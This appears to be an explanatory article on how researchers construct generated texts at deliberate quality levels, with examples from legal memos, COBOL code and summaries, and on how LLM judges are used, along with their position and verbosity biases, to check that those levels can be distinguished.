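# Using LLM judges to check that constructed quality levels of generated text can be told apart

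## Why do researchers construct texts of known quality, and why must the levels be checked?

In the study of machine-generated text, an evaluator is any person, rubric, metric or model that assesses how good a text is. Developers of language models depend on evaluators to compare models and to supply the reward signal in training. A legal memo has no fixed test of correctness of the kind that sums and code often have, so a person or model has to read it and judge its quality.

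Human readers are slow and expensive, so LLM judges now do much of this reading. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. People and LLM judges mostly evaluate texts in one of two ways. In rubric scoring, the evaluator reads one text at a time and awards points against a list of criteria set in advance, e.g. "identifies the relevant clause: 2 points". In pairwise comparison, the evaluator reads two texts and picks the better one, and doesn't need a list of criteria.

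How would anyone find out whether an evaluator is any good? One common test is to produce several answers to the same task at deliberately different levels of quality, hide the levels, and see whether the evaluator puts the answers in the intended order. Take a task from the legal benchmark that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, released: find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control of the company would trigger. Three made-up answers might run like this:

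- Intermediate: "The customer may be able to end the agreement if the company is sold."
- Good: "Section 9.2 lets the customer terminate within 30 days of a change of control. The buyer should ask for the customer's consent."
- Excellent: "Section 9.2 lets the customer terminate within 30 days of a change of control. The definition covers a merger or a sale of shares but leaves out a sale of assets, so the structure of the deal decides whether the right arises. If the parties choose a merger, get a waiver before signing."

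Each of these grades is a constructed quality level, a grade a text gets from how it was produced, before anyone assesses it. The differences are easy to see in the toy example, but real answers run to several pages, and a model told to write a memo of intermediate quality may well write a good one.

The levels need checking because texts constructed to differ in quality may not differ. Suppose the two texts are interchangeable in three pairs out of ten. A flawless evaluator can only guess on those three, so its expected score is 85%, not 100%. If the texts are interchangeable in every pair, its expected score is 50%, and a researcher who skipped the check will blame the evaluator for a fault in the test material.

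### The circularity problem

It may seem odd to manufacture texts at all. Why not collect some ordinary ones and ask experts which are better?

But experts have to express their judgments in some format, and that format may be one of the methods being tested. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether rubric scoring or pairwise comparison measures legal quality better. Using experts' pairwise preferences as the standard would favor pairwise comparison regardless of its merits, just as using their rubric totals would favor rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues describe each method as itself a definition of quality, which therefore can't also be the standard for judging its competitors.

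The same problem arises in a slightly different form with models. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims to test whether LLM judges could detect when a claim went beyond its evidence. They had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, because using a model for this would have meant testing a model against itself.

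The standard used to test a method has to come from outside that method. Open-ended writing has no perfect source for such a standard, and Yang and colleagues sort the workarounds into three kinds: agreement among raters, an external criterion, and deliberate construction.

### Three indirect strategies

Agreement among raters is the oldest and cheapest of these checks. If several people score the same texts independently and their scores match, they are presumably responding to the same thing, but their agreement doesn't show what that thing is.

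*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses 1,600 summaries of news articles that two separate panels had rated, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. Both panels were internally consistent. On coherence, for instance, the reliability of the averaged scores was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, on a scale where 1 means no noise. Yet the two panels' averages barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.006 and 0.072 depending on the quality being rated. The crowd's scores varied with the article and hardly at all with which of 16 systems had written the summary, almost as if the crowdworkers had been rating the news stories. An LLM judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd, so it looked decent or useless depending on the panel.

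These results come from a single dataset, and the experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round, so the panels differed in procedure as well as in expertise. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. Still, the results are enough to show that we can't infer from raters' agreement that they are measuring quality. Raters can be consistent because they don't respond to differences in quality, and Chen and colleagues found that this was largely true of seven LLM judges. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have made a difference.

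An external criterion avoids raters' opinions altogether. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, took hard questions with known answers in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and sampled several responses to each from one model. They kept the questions on which the model had been right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs in which one response is better for a reason that doesn't depend on anybody's taste. Because both responses came from the same model, differences in house style were also small. (Even here the criterion needed some care. The automatic checkers had marked some correct solutions wrong over trivial formatting, and the team had to filter those out.)

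Correctness can measure quality only when a task has a checkable answer. For other tasks, researchers can look for a proxy, but proxies tend to be unreliable. Asking an evaluator which of two legal briefs won its case, for example, is a poor test of whether it can judge their quality. As Yang and colleagues point out, strong briefs lose on bad facts and weak briefs win when the law is on their side. An evaluator might therefore predict outcomes well by tracking the facts or the judge's leanings, or predict them badly and still be an excellent reader of briefs. Correctness is also too coarse a standard to distinguish a good memo from an excellent one.

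To construct texts of known quality, a researcher makes one text better and another worse and records which is which, rather than trying to discover which is better. The clearest cases use rules that a program can check. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a set number of paragraphs or certain keywords. For each prompt they produced one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. Simple string checks verified compliance, so the levels had an external criterion as well as a record of how the answers were made.

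No string check exists for quality in a broader sense, so the researcher has to trust the construction method. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on a related problem, describes a trade-off between two ways of making whole test sets of graded quality. Swapping weaker models into the generation process gave more realistic material with finer gradations, while deliberately damaging a finished test set gave more control over the size of the quality gap. The first method assumes that stronger models write better material, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

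The deeper weakness of construction is that a recipe changes more than quality. If an instruction to be excellent also yields more headings and longer sentences, an evaluator can recover the intended order from the headings. Chen and colleagues tested for this problem in five public sets of labelled text pairs. Simple predictors using only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would give about 50%. The labels in one of those sets are human votes, so the problem isn't limited to construction. But researchers who construct their texts introduce these surface differences themselves and have the best chance of finding them.

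Constructing the quality levels avoids circularity because their order doesn't come from an evaluator. But this also means that nobody has yet confirmed the texts differ in quality as intended.

### Why comparisons stay within a task

An excellent answer to a hard question may look worse than an intermediate answer to an easy one. If a researcher freely mixed easy and hard questions, an evaluator could appear to recognise quality when it was only recognising which questions were easy.

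A little notation makes the remedy clear. Write the score of answer *y* to task *x* as

s(x, y) = d(x) + q(x, y),

where d(x) is whatever the task does to every answer alike and q(x, y) is the part that belongs to this particular answer. For two answers to the same task, the difference in scores is q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂), and d(x) has dropped out. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on reward models (models that score responses during training), states the general point: add any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and every comparison within a prompt comes out exactly as before.

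Differences between tasks can account for most of the variation in quality scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference labels. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over the whole pool but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the judge's apparent skill was therefore agreement with the labels about which prompts tended to get good answers.

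Because of the same subtraction, comparing answers within a task can't show that all three are bad. The comparison will still rank them, even if the "excellent" one is poor.

### Why pairs are often preferred to scores

The case for pairs goes back to the psychology of perception. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who decides, over and over, which of two specimens is better. The specimens might be samples of handwriting or English compositions. The observer is not consistent, and gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone used the inconsistency as the measuring device: the more lopsided the verdicts, the further apart the two specimens must lie. In the simplest version of the law,

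S₁ − S₂ = √2 · z(p),

where p is the share of verdicts in favour of specimen 1, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with that share below it, and the unit is the spread of impressions that a single specimen produces. An even split puts the specimens at the same place. A 75% share puts them about 0.95 units apart, and a 90% share about 1.8. The observer never has to produce a number, only a "better" or a "worse". (A close relative, the Bradley-Terry model, does the same job in most current work.)

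Yang and colleagues credit Thurstone with the observation that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Thurstone's 1927 paper presents a theory of how to build a scale from comparisons, but doesn't test that claim. Later work on essay grading found that comparisons help where rubrics are unreliable. When raters use rubrics to grade complex writing, their overall impression is known to affect their scores on individual criteria, and they can't reward strengths that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

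*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers early evidence for language models from a test on ten documents. The researchers ranked the documents by writing style according to their collective taste. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, then either graded each document from 1 to 10 or judged all 45 possible pairs. Agreement with the human ranking was measured by Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.79 for pairs and 0.61 for grades. With so few documents and the researchers' own preferences as the standard, the result is weak evidence and mainly of historical interest.

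In Landesberg's test of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time when it scored them separately, largely because it used only about 20 of the values on a scale from 0 to 100. When it was prompted to compare the answers directly, ties fell to 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels rated one answer higher, GPT-5 picked that answer in 78.5% of direct comparisons, so the scoring format had hidden differences that the judge could often detect.

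A serious counterargument is that comparing answers in pairs magnifies every difference, including the ones that don't matter. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected, rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had them judged again. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, against 9% for preferences derived from separate scores. When two answers were equally good by design, the judges declared a tie in at most 7.3% of direct comparisons, though the prompt allowed ties, while separate scores were identical at least 84.6% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two small OpenAI models, which still picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than half a point out of ten, and often picked a different winner on a second run.

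Those judges were small or are now dated, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to current judges, though the trade-off likely does. A researcher who only wants to find out whether two levels differ at all wants a sensitive method, which favours pairwise comparison. The same sensitivity makes it risky to conclude that the text that wins a comparison is of higher quality.

### Four claims behind a level label

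When a researcher calls a generated text "excellent", the word can carry four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

- The generator received different instructions for this text than for the "good" one (or came from a different recipe in some other way).
- The texts differ detectably, i.e. an evaluator who doesn't know the levels can tell them apart more often than chance.
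- The texts differ in quality, so that the "excellent" one really does the task better.
- The texts differ as real work does, so that the gap between them resembles the gap between better and worse texts that people or models produce in the ordinary course of things.

The claim about instructions can be confirmed from records, without an experiment. Sometimes it is the only claim available. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, includes a dataset of 100 texts sorted into strata such as "excellent" and "good". A fixed program assigned the strata using descriptions that accompanied the texts when they were generated, and the documentation states that these tags are "not independently authored annotations".

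Any of the later claims can fail while the earlier ones hold. A model may ignore the instruction and produce texts that an evaluator can't tell apart. An evaluator may be able to tell the texts apart only because one has more tables. Or the texts may differ in quality, but in an artificial way. Yang and colleagues raise this worry about their own material, in which depth, precision, clarity and the other qualities rise and fall together, whereas a real brief is often deep but imprecise, or thorough but hard to follow.

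An LLM judge's check directly tests only whether the texts differ detectably. If a judge picks the higher-level text well over half the time, some feature of the texts varies with the level and affects the judge's choices. That feature may not be quality, even if the prompt asks about quality. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested were instructed to consider only compliance with the formatting rules, but they still tended to favour the more assertive answer. To conclude that the higher-level texts are better, a researcher has to assume that the judge tracks quality, but the constructed levels were supposed to help test whether an evaluator does that. The judge's verdict is even less informative about whether the texts resemble real work, since the judge compares the constructed texts only with each other. To check that resemblance, Yang and colleagues consulted a lawyer with more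 than 30 years in practice.

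## How are different quality levels built into generated text?

A researcher can lower the quality of a text at almost any stage of its production. They can ask a model for a worse answer, give the task to a weaker model, interfere with the model's choice of words, or damage a finished text. Some of these methods allow much finer control over the gap between levels than others. They also leave different traces, which are features that vary with the quality level but aren't part of quality.

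### Asking one model for a level

Yang and colleagues produced different quality levels by asking the model for them. Their benchmark contains 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set that the legal AI company Harvey built with former attorneys from large law firms. Sixteen of the tasks concern transactions and 14 concern litigation. One task is to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to draft questions for prospective jurors. When a task came with documents, the researchers split them into chunks and gave the model the ten most similar to the task prompt.

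Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the answers. Its prompt contained a quality profile with a grade on each of six dimensions:

- Analytical depth: how far the answer follows implications and second-order effects.
- Precision: whether it engages with exact wording or only paraphrases.
- Completeness: how many of the relevant points it covers.
- Reasoning clarity: how explicitly it sets out the chain of logic.
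- Judgment: how willing it is to take a position.
- Nuance: how it handles ambiguity, exceptions and competing readings.

The prompt template gave all six dimensions the same grade, either excellent, good or intermediate. Nothing else in it changed between levels, including a long set of formatting rules (a title line, numbered sections, plenty of tables, a summary or conclusion at the end), so texts at different levels should have broadly similar layouts.

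The prompt defines the dimensions but not the grades. The grade names indicate only that excellent ranks above good and good above intermediate, so Claude has to infer how a good treatment of ambiguity differs from an excellent one. The researchers could therefore influence the size of the gap between grades only through their choice of the three adjectives.

They generated 50 answers for every combination of task and level, 4,500 in all. With only one answer per level, an intermediate answer that turned out well by luck would make the whole level look better than it is.

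The researchers also tried varying the size of the model and its thinking budget (how much reasoning it may do before answering). The lawyer, a specialist in transactions, reviewed the approaches and judged that the prompted differences realistically reflected the variation in work by associates, the more junior lawyers at a firm. The researchers give this resemblance as their reason for choosing prompting and don't analyse it further. One plausible explanation is that an associate's weaker memo is usually competent but stops a step too early, while a small model makes mistakes that few lawyers would make. The lawyer's judgment is one person's opinion, and the same person's feedback had shaped the format of the answers over two rounds.

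Yang and colleagues give two reasons for using generated memos instead of real ones by junior and senior lawyers. Getting lawyers to write at several calibrated levels for 30 tasks would take a lot of expert time, and calibrating their work would bring back the circularity problem. Benchmarks like theirs also mostly serve to evaluate models, so variation among model outputs may be more relevant than variation among lawyers.

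The researchers ran a further experiment with mixed profiles to weaken the most obvious trace of this recipe, which is that the dimensions rise and fall together. They counted intermediate as 1, good as 2 and excellent as 3, and used all 50 profiles with an average of 1.5 and all 50 with an average of 2.5. An answer from the lower group could be excellent on nuance and intermediate on most other dimensions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, preferred the answer with the higher average in 58% of 1,500 pairs, so the difference in quality was still modestly detectable when the dimensions didn't change together. The human lawyers didn't judge these mixed answers.

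Other traces are harder to remove. Higher grades produced longer answers, and Yang and colleagues concede that a grade may also affect style in ways a reader could detect without considering the legal substance.

### Using stronger and weaker models

A researcher can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes REFINE, a system that IBM uses to test LLM judges of computer code. One of its tasks is translating COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. Three Llama 3 models, with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, translated the same 241 snippets using the same prompt, and the size of the model determined the quality level assigned to each translation.

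Smaller models often write invalid Java, keep calls that belong to the source language, or leave out unusual cases. Fandina and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody planted these errors, because a judge that will later evaluate models is then given the kind of mistake that models really make.

Researchers can control the quality gap only crudely because they have to choose among existing models. The top Llama model is about 23 times the size of the middle one, which is three times the size of the bottom one, and parameter counts don't translate into quality at any known rate. A small model will also get some easy snippets right, and on those there may be no gap.

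Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, used a wider pool of models to generate answers of mixed quality for training an LLM judge to apply rubrics. They sorted the models into low, middle and high tiers by capability. (The text gives the total as 16 models, but the list names 18.) Each question got one answer from the low tier, two from different models in the middle tier, and one from the high tier.

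Low-tier models are described as often breaking detailed prohibitions in the instructions, middle-tier models as following the standard rules with mixed results on edge cases, and high-tier models as meeting most of the rubric's requirements. The middle tier gets double weight because even an untrained judge will correctly mark an answer that is blatantly right or wrong, so a judge learns little from it.

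Liu and colleagues use the tiers to get a spread of quality, and don't treat a tier as the correct grade for an answer. This is safer than ranking answers by tier, because it does no harm if a small model answers a question better than a frontier model. In a test of evaluators whose answer key was based on tiers, the same reversal would make the key wrong for that question.

When stronger and weaker models write the different levels, an evaluator could learn to recognise the strong model by its habits of phrasing and layout, without assessing what it wrote. REFINE's translation task probably limits this problem by using models from one family. RECURSE rotates models from several developers through each tier, so no single developer's style marks a level, though the strongest models may still share some habits that the weakest lack.

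### Degrading the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a procedure called decoding picks one. Normal decoding favours the likely tokens. Fandina and colleagues designed a decoder, DeQrease, that deliberately favours less likely ones:

1. Take a good baseline text and copy its opening unchanged. The *prefix length* sets what fraction to copy, and a shorter prefix leaves more of the text to degrade.
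2. Have the model rank the possible next tokens, and discard all but the *k* most likely. A larger *k* lets in worse candidates.
3. Shift probability from the top of this shortlist towards the bottom. The *temperature*, a number above 1, sets how strongly.
4. Draw a token, add it to the text, and go back to step 2 until the text is finished.

The top tokens stay available throughout but lose much of their advantage. The experiments used a temperature of 7, which would be extreme in ordinary temperature sampling. There, a temperature of *t* raises the probability ratio between two tokens to the power 1/*t*, so at *t* = 7 a token that was 20 times as likely as another becomes only about 1.5 times as likely.

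The researchers used DeQrease on summaries of 285 synthetic COBOL programs. A large Llama model wrote the top-level summaries with normal decoding, and a smaller IBM model, Granite 8B, produced the middle and low levels with DeQrease. They tried a coarse and a fine setting, then measured the gaps with LLM evaluators that scored each summary out of 100:

| Setting | Prefix kept (middle level) | Prefix kept (low level) | *k* | Gap, top to middle | Gap, middle to low |
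|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 70% | 40% | 8 | 11.8 points | 18.4 points |
| Fine | 80% | 60% | 7 | 7.3 points | 13.0 points |

Varying how much of the good text is kept does adjust quality, in the sense that keeping more shrinks the gap. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because the researchers had already discarded sets of summaries that their evaluators scored in the wrong order.

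Fandina and colleagues recommend the method for summaries and explanations, where the bad versions should stay coherent and contain subtle errors. The errors are less subtle in their own example, which summarizes a program that finds connected components in a graph. The middle-quality summary starts well but then discusses how widely industry uses COBOL, in visibly broken English. The low-quality summary goes wrong sooner and misdescribes variables and functions.

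An evaluator could rank these summaries without knowing any COBOL, just by noticing how early the prose becomes incoherent. The top and middle levels differ in model as well as decoder, which gives a judge another cue. If a judge separates those two levels, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to DeQrease.

### Putting errors into good text

The most direct method is to start with a good text and damage it. *DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic example, does this to reference texts for summarisation, story completion, question answering and translation. For character-level damage, a program deletes letters or adds typos. For word-level damage, an LLM inserts grammatical errors or replaces real names with fictional ones. Sentence-level damage depends on the task. For example, a program might shuffle the sentences of a summary or attach the wrong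 ending to a story.

Where the texts were long enough, the researchers made minor and major versions of most kinds of damage, which gave them rough control over the gap in quality. They also asked ten experts which aspect of quality each kind of damage should lower most. When a judge marked a text down for shuffled sentences, they could then check whether it had lowered the score for coherence or for an irrelevant aspect.

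The scheme compares each damaged set with the original, so it tests whether a judge can tell sound text from faulty text but doesn't produce several levels of quality. Much of the damage is also superficial, and a spelling checker could find most of the typos.

REFINE's version, *domain-aware error injection*, uses mistakes a programmer might make and does produce graded quality levels. It starts from 300 COBOL passages from a client's real application, each paired with an instruction in plain English. To make the middle level, a large Llama model introduced two syntax or logic errors, such as a misspelled command, a reversed comparison or a missing end statement. To make the low level, the model located all the names in the damaged code and changed half of them.

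Because the low version keeps the faults of the middle one, the intended order is fairly likely to hold, but it still depends on how the model carries out the instruction. For example, if the model renames a variable everywhere it appears, the code may be harder to read but work just as well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built the most tightly specified ladder, with programs in C++, Java and Python. They define a program's level by the work it would take to make it fit for use:

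- 5: ready for production.
- 4: works correctly, but needs a minor tweak to improve the quality of the code.
- 3: works correctly, but needs major restructuring to improve the quality of the code.
- 2: doesn't work correctly, and a minor tweak would repair it.
- 1: doesn't work correctly, and needs major restructuring.
- 0: so flawed that rewriting it would be quicker than repairing it.

They wrote 45 rules for changing a program, each with a ceiling on the level of the result. If an LLM applies rules *u*₁ to *u*ₙ to a program *p*, the target level of the changed program *p*′ is

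s(p′) = min(s(p), c(u₁), …, c(uₙ)),

where c(u) is the ceiling of rule *u*. To make a level-2 program, for instance, the system starts from a level-5 program and draws up to five rules. At least one has a ceiling of 2, and none has a lower one. Some of the others may have a ceiling of 5, which means they rewrite the code without harming it. In one example, the LLM added a harmless validity flag to a function that cleans up a string of digits, plus a needless conversion to a number that fails on other characters. The harmless change is useful here, because an evaluator can't assume that every odd-looking line is a fault.

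The researchers then ran tests on the code as an independent check. Programs at levels 3 and 4 had to pass every test, and programs at levels 1 and 2 had to fail at least one. For level 0, the researchers paired a program with the requirements of an unrelated task instead of writing bad code.

The tests can't distinguish a minor fix from a major one, so a programmer with more than ten years' experience reviewed the changes to separate level 1 from 2 and level 3 from 4. Even with explicit rules and working tests, only 73% of the 1,962 programs in the final benchmark kept their target level. If that count includes the 330 programs at level 0, which needed no review, the share for the rest is closer to two thirds.

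Using the minimum in the formula is also debatable, because faults then don't add up. A program with four small bugs has the same target as a program with one, even though the four would take longer to fix.

All of these methods leave isolated faults in otherwise excellent text, which rewards an evaluator for finding small errors. Weak memos and essays more often suffer from omissions or incomplete reasoning, and an evaluator's ability to find a reversed comparison is weak evidence that it would notice a missing argument.

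### Asking for a better and a worse answer together

Another method is to have one model write both answers in a single response, with instructions about which qualities may differ. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, did this for 500 questions in mathematics and science. They gave GPT-4-Turbo each question with its official answer and asked for two new versions, as equal in length as possible. Both had to be accurate and complete. The better one also had to be clear, coherent and satisfying to the user, and the worse one had to lack those three qualities.

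Ye and colleagues were studying the biases of LLM judges and wanted pairs of answers with a stable difference in quality. They could then alter one answer, for example by padding it with redundant sentences, and see whether the judge changed its verdict. A pair that already differed in length would have been useless for this.

This is the most direct attempt among the recipes here to keep unwanted traces out. But equal length is only an instruction in the prompt, and a model may not follow it. The description of the worse answer is also somewhat inconsistent. In the paper, the worse answer has complete reasoning but lower overall quality, while in the prompt it lacks logical coherence.

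The model again determines the size of the quality gap. Because it writes the two answers side by side, it can exaggerate the contrast and may produce unrealistic answers. For example, an answer that is accurate and complete but deliberately muddled is unusual outside an experiment.

### Obvious gaps and realistic gaps

An obvious gap between quality levels makes the intended order more reliable but also makes the levels easy to tell apart. When IBM's researchers tested judges on the COBOL code with inserted errors, the weakest model failed and all the others got high, closely bunched scores. The test could identify a bad judge but not the best of the remaining ones.

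Large quality gaps can hide a judge's weaknesses too. Ye and colleagues measured how often six LLM judges gave the same verdict when they saw the same pair twice. Rates ranged from 97% to 99.9% on the better-and-worse pairs, but only from 86% to 93% on pairs from existing preference datasets. Biases also distorted verdicts more on the preference pairs. The researchers suggest that the quality gap was smaller in those pairs, so other factors could influence the verdict more. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the two sets contained different questions and the team mostly tested different biases on each.

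Yang and colleagues chose a more ambiguous recipe, with a narrower gap between quality levels, because they worried that a wider gap would make pairwise comparison trivial and create a ceiling effect. With some of their alternative recipes, such as different model sizes, an LLM judge agreed with the intended order up to 90% of the time. The narrower gap makes the intended order less certain, since an intermediate memo can turn out better than a good one, whereas a program that has just lost its end statement is almost certainly worse than it was.

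Fandina and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing judges in stages. In the summary task, they ran 12 combinations of judge model and prompt on the coarse levels, dropped the clear failures, and tested the top three on the fine levels, where all three did worse. This approach relies on a method with adjustable quality levels, like DeQrease, and is harder to use when the levels come from three adjectives or a handful of available models.

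A smaller gap isn't necessarily realistic, though. A DeQrease summary that goes wrong in its last fifth may score only a few points below the original and still be unlike anything a person or a normally functioning model would write. The difference between a 70-billion and a 1-billion-parameter model is large, but it occurs in practice. Which differences are realistic depends on what the evaluator will judge. IBM's teams use their judges to help decide whether a model is ready for release, so errors from actual models are a sensible test. For a judge of legal memos, a sensible test is closer to the difference Yang and colleagues' lawyer looked for, between one associate's competent draft and another's better one.

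## How does an LLM judge check that the levels can be told apart?

The usual check is a blind comparison. An LLM judge reads two answers to the same task, one from each level, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. Yang and colleagues ran this check on their legal memos with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In general, the procedure goes like this:

1. Draw two answers to one task from adjacent levels, e.g. an excellent one and a good one. With 50 answers per level, each legal task offers 2,500 such pairs, so the researcher has to take a sample.
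2. Hide the levels. GPT-5.4 saw only a "Candidate A" and a "Candidate B", without the quality profiles behind them.
3. Decide which answer comes first. The researcher can randomise the order, or show the judge every pair twice and swap the answers the second time.
4. State the standard by which the judge should choose.
5. Collect a verdict for A or B, or possibly a tie.
6. Count how often the judge picked the answer from the higher level. This share is the win rate, and a judge that has to choose but can't tell the levels apart should end up near 50%.

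Researchers compare adjacent levels because those should be the hardest to tell apart. If excellent text beats good text and good text beats intermediate text, excellent text should beat intermediate text by a wider margin.

GPT-5.4 was prompted to act as a senior lawyer reviewing another lawyer's work. It was given the task and relevant extracts from the documents, and had to say which of two submissions was the stronger legal work product. It had to prioritize legal accuracy, responsiveness to the task, use of the materials, clarity and judgment, and not reward verbosity by itself. It could answer "equal" only if the two were "genuinely indistinguishable in quality". It also had to give a confidence between 0 and 1 and a brief rationale. Because the judge had only extracts, it probably couldn't notice if both answers had missed a clause elsewhere in a long contract.

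GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good answer to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. A judge that recognised the better answer in 38% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 69% on average. GPT-5.4 may work differently, for instance by detecting a slight difference in every pair and often getting it wrong. Either way, the levels differ on average, but the result for a single pair is weak evidence of which level is better.

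Yang and colleagues don't report three details needed to interpret the counts: whether they randomised or swapped the order of the answers, how many verdicts were "equal", and how they spread the 100 comparisons over the 30 tasks. If most of the comparisons came from a handful of tasks, the levels might separate well on those and hardly at all on the others.

### Why settle for 69%?

Yang and colleagues rejected recipes that reached as much as 90% agreement. If the judge flips a coin whenever it can't recognise the better answer, 90% agreement means that it recognises the better answer in 80% of pairs. A researcher who only wanted proof that the levels differ would prefer this result.

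The levels were meant for comparing two ways of evaluating text, so the quality gap between them should be neither too wide nor too narrow. Suppose the gap were so wide that lawyers got the order right 98% of the time with pairwise comparison and 96% with rubrics. Both methods would look excellent, and there would be little room to show that one is better on harder material. If the win rate were 50%, there would be no order to recover.

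The agreement rates came from pairwise comparison, which was one of the two methods under test. Considering these rates when choosing a recipe lets that method slightly influence the test material. The problem is probably limited here, because the researchers rejected the recipes on which the pairwise judge did best and also relied on an experienced lawyer's opinion.

### The same judge with a different prompt

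Yang and colleagues also measured how well GPT-5.4 recovered the levels as one of the study's evaluators. It compared the same sets of answers as the human lawyers. Each set had one answer from each level, and GPT-5.4 compared all three pairs. A third of the comparisons therefore put an excellent answer against an intermediate one, which should have been easier than any comparison in the check. If adjacent levels separate at 67% to 69%, the overall win rate should be at least that high, but it was 59.9%.

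The two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Separation check | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Senior lawyer reviewing another lawyer's work | Careful legal evaluator |
| Standard | Accuracy, responsiveness, use of materials, clarity, judgment | Which answer better satisfies the task |
| Verbosity | Not to be rewarded by itself | No instruction |
| Possible verdicts | A, B or "equal" | A or B |
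| Pairs | Adjacent levels only | All three pairings |
| Win rate | 69% and 67% | 59.9% |

The pattern across levels changed too. In the check, the two gaps looked almost the same size. In the main study, Yang and colleagues pooled GPT-5.4's verdicts within each task and tested whether each pair of levels came out in the right order. Good ranked above intermediate in 26 of the 30 tasks, but excellent ranked above good in only 17. Excellent ranked above intermediate in 21, so with this prompt, the judge ordered fewer tasks correctly across the wider constructed gap than across the narrower step from intermediate to good.

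One possible reason for the drop in win rate is the difference in the stated standard. The check's prompt named clarity and judgment, and the quality profile's six dimensions included reasoning clarity and judgment. The prompt's list may have directed GPT-5.4 towards the qualities that the recipe varied, whereas "better satisfies the task" left it free to prefer a shorter answer that was adequate.

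The instruction about verbosity is a less likely explanation. Answers at higher levels were longer, so a judge that discounts length should pick the higher level less often, but the check had the higher win rate.

If the researchers left out "equal" verdicts, the check's figures could be higher than a forced choice on the same pairs would give. If the 100 comparisons include ties, each tie takes away a possible win, which makes the drop harder to explain. The order of the answers could also have helped the higher level in the check, if the excellent answer was usually in the position the judge favours. Luck also played some part, since a count out of 100 can easily be several points off.

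The published results don't show which of these explanations is right. To find the cause, a researcher could run both prompts on the same pairs in both orders and then change one feature at a time. The answers themselves probably aren't the cause, because seven other models given the forced-choice prompt all had higher win rates, up to 89%. GPT-5.4's 59.9% is therefore specific to the judge and prompt used, as are the 69% and 67%.

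### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It can determine whether a check finds a separation between levels. For example, a judge might pick the higher-level answer 80% of the time when that answer comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Using this judge on the same texts, a researcher would report a clear separation if the higher level always came first, but none if it always came second.

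Showing both orders equally often solves most of this problem. Suppose the two texts are interchangeable and the judge picks whichever comes first with probability *b*. The higher-level text then wins with probability *b* when it is first and 1 − *b* when it is second, and the average is

½ [*b* + (1 − *b*)] = ½,

however biased the judge is. Randomising the order gives the same result in the long run, though in a sample of 100 one order may come up more often than the other. Swapping every pair doubles the cost, but it also reveals which verdicts depended on the order.

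In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the position bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert human verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.3 for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, which had the fourth-largest bias. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the largest, at 19.2 points. They switched off built-in reasoning for GPT-5.4 and several other judges, so the figures may differ in normal use.

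If the excellent answer was always in the favoured position, a bias of 8.3 points could turn a true 50% into about 58%. That could explain a good part of the gap between 50% and Yang and colleagues' 69%, but not all of it. If the order was random, the bias would have pulled the result towards 50%, and the levels may be further apart than the 69% suggests.

Averages like these can also hide many unstable verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length and showed each of 1,200 pairs in both orders. When GPT-5-mini read the article first and had to choose, it picked whichever summary came first both times in 15% of pairs and whichever came second both times in 12%. These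 tendencies nearly cancel, so its overall preference for the first position was under 2 points, even though the order decided the winner in 27% of pairs. Across judges and prompt layouts, this share ranged from 24% to 53%.

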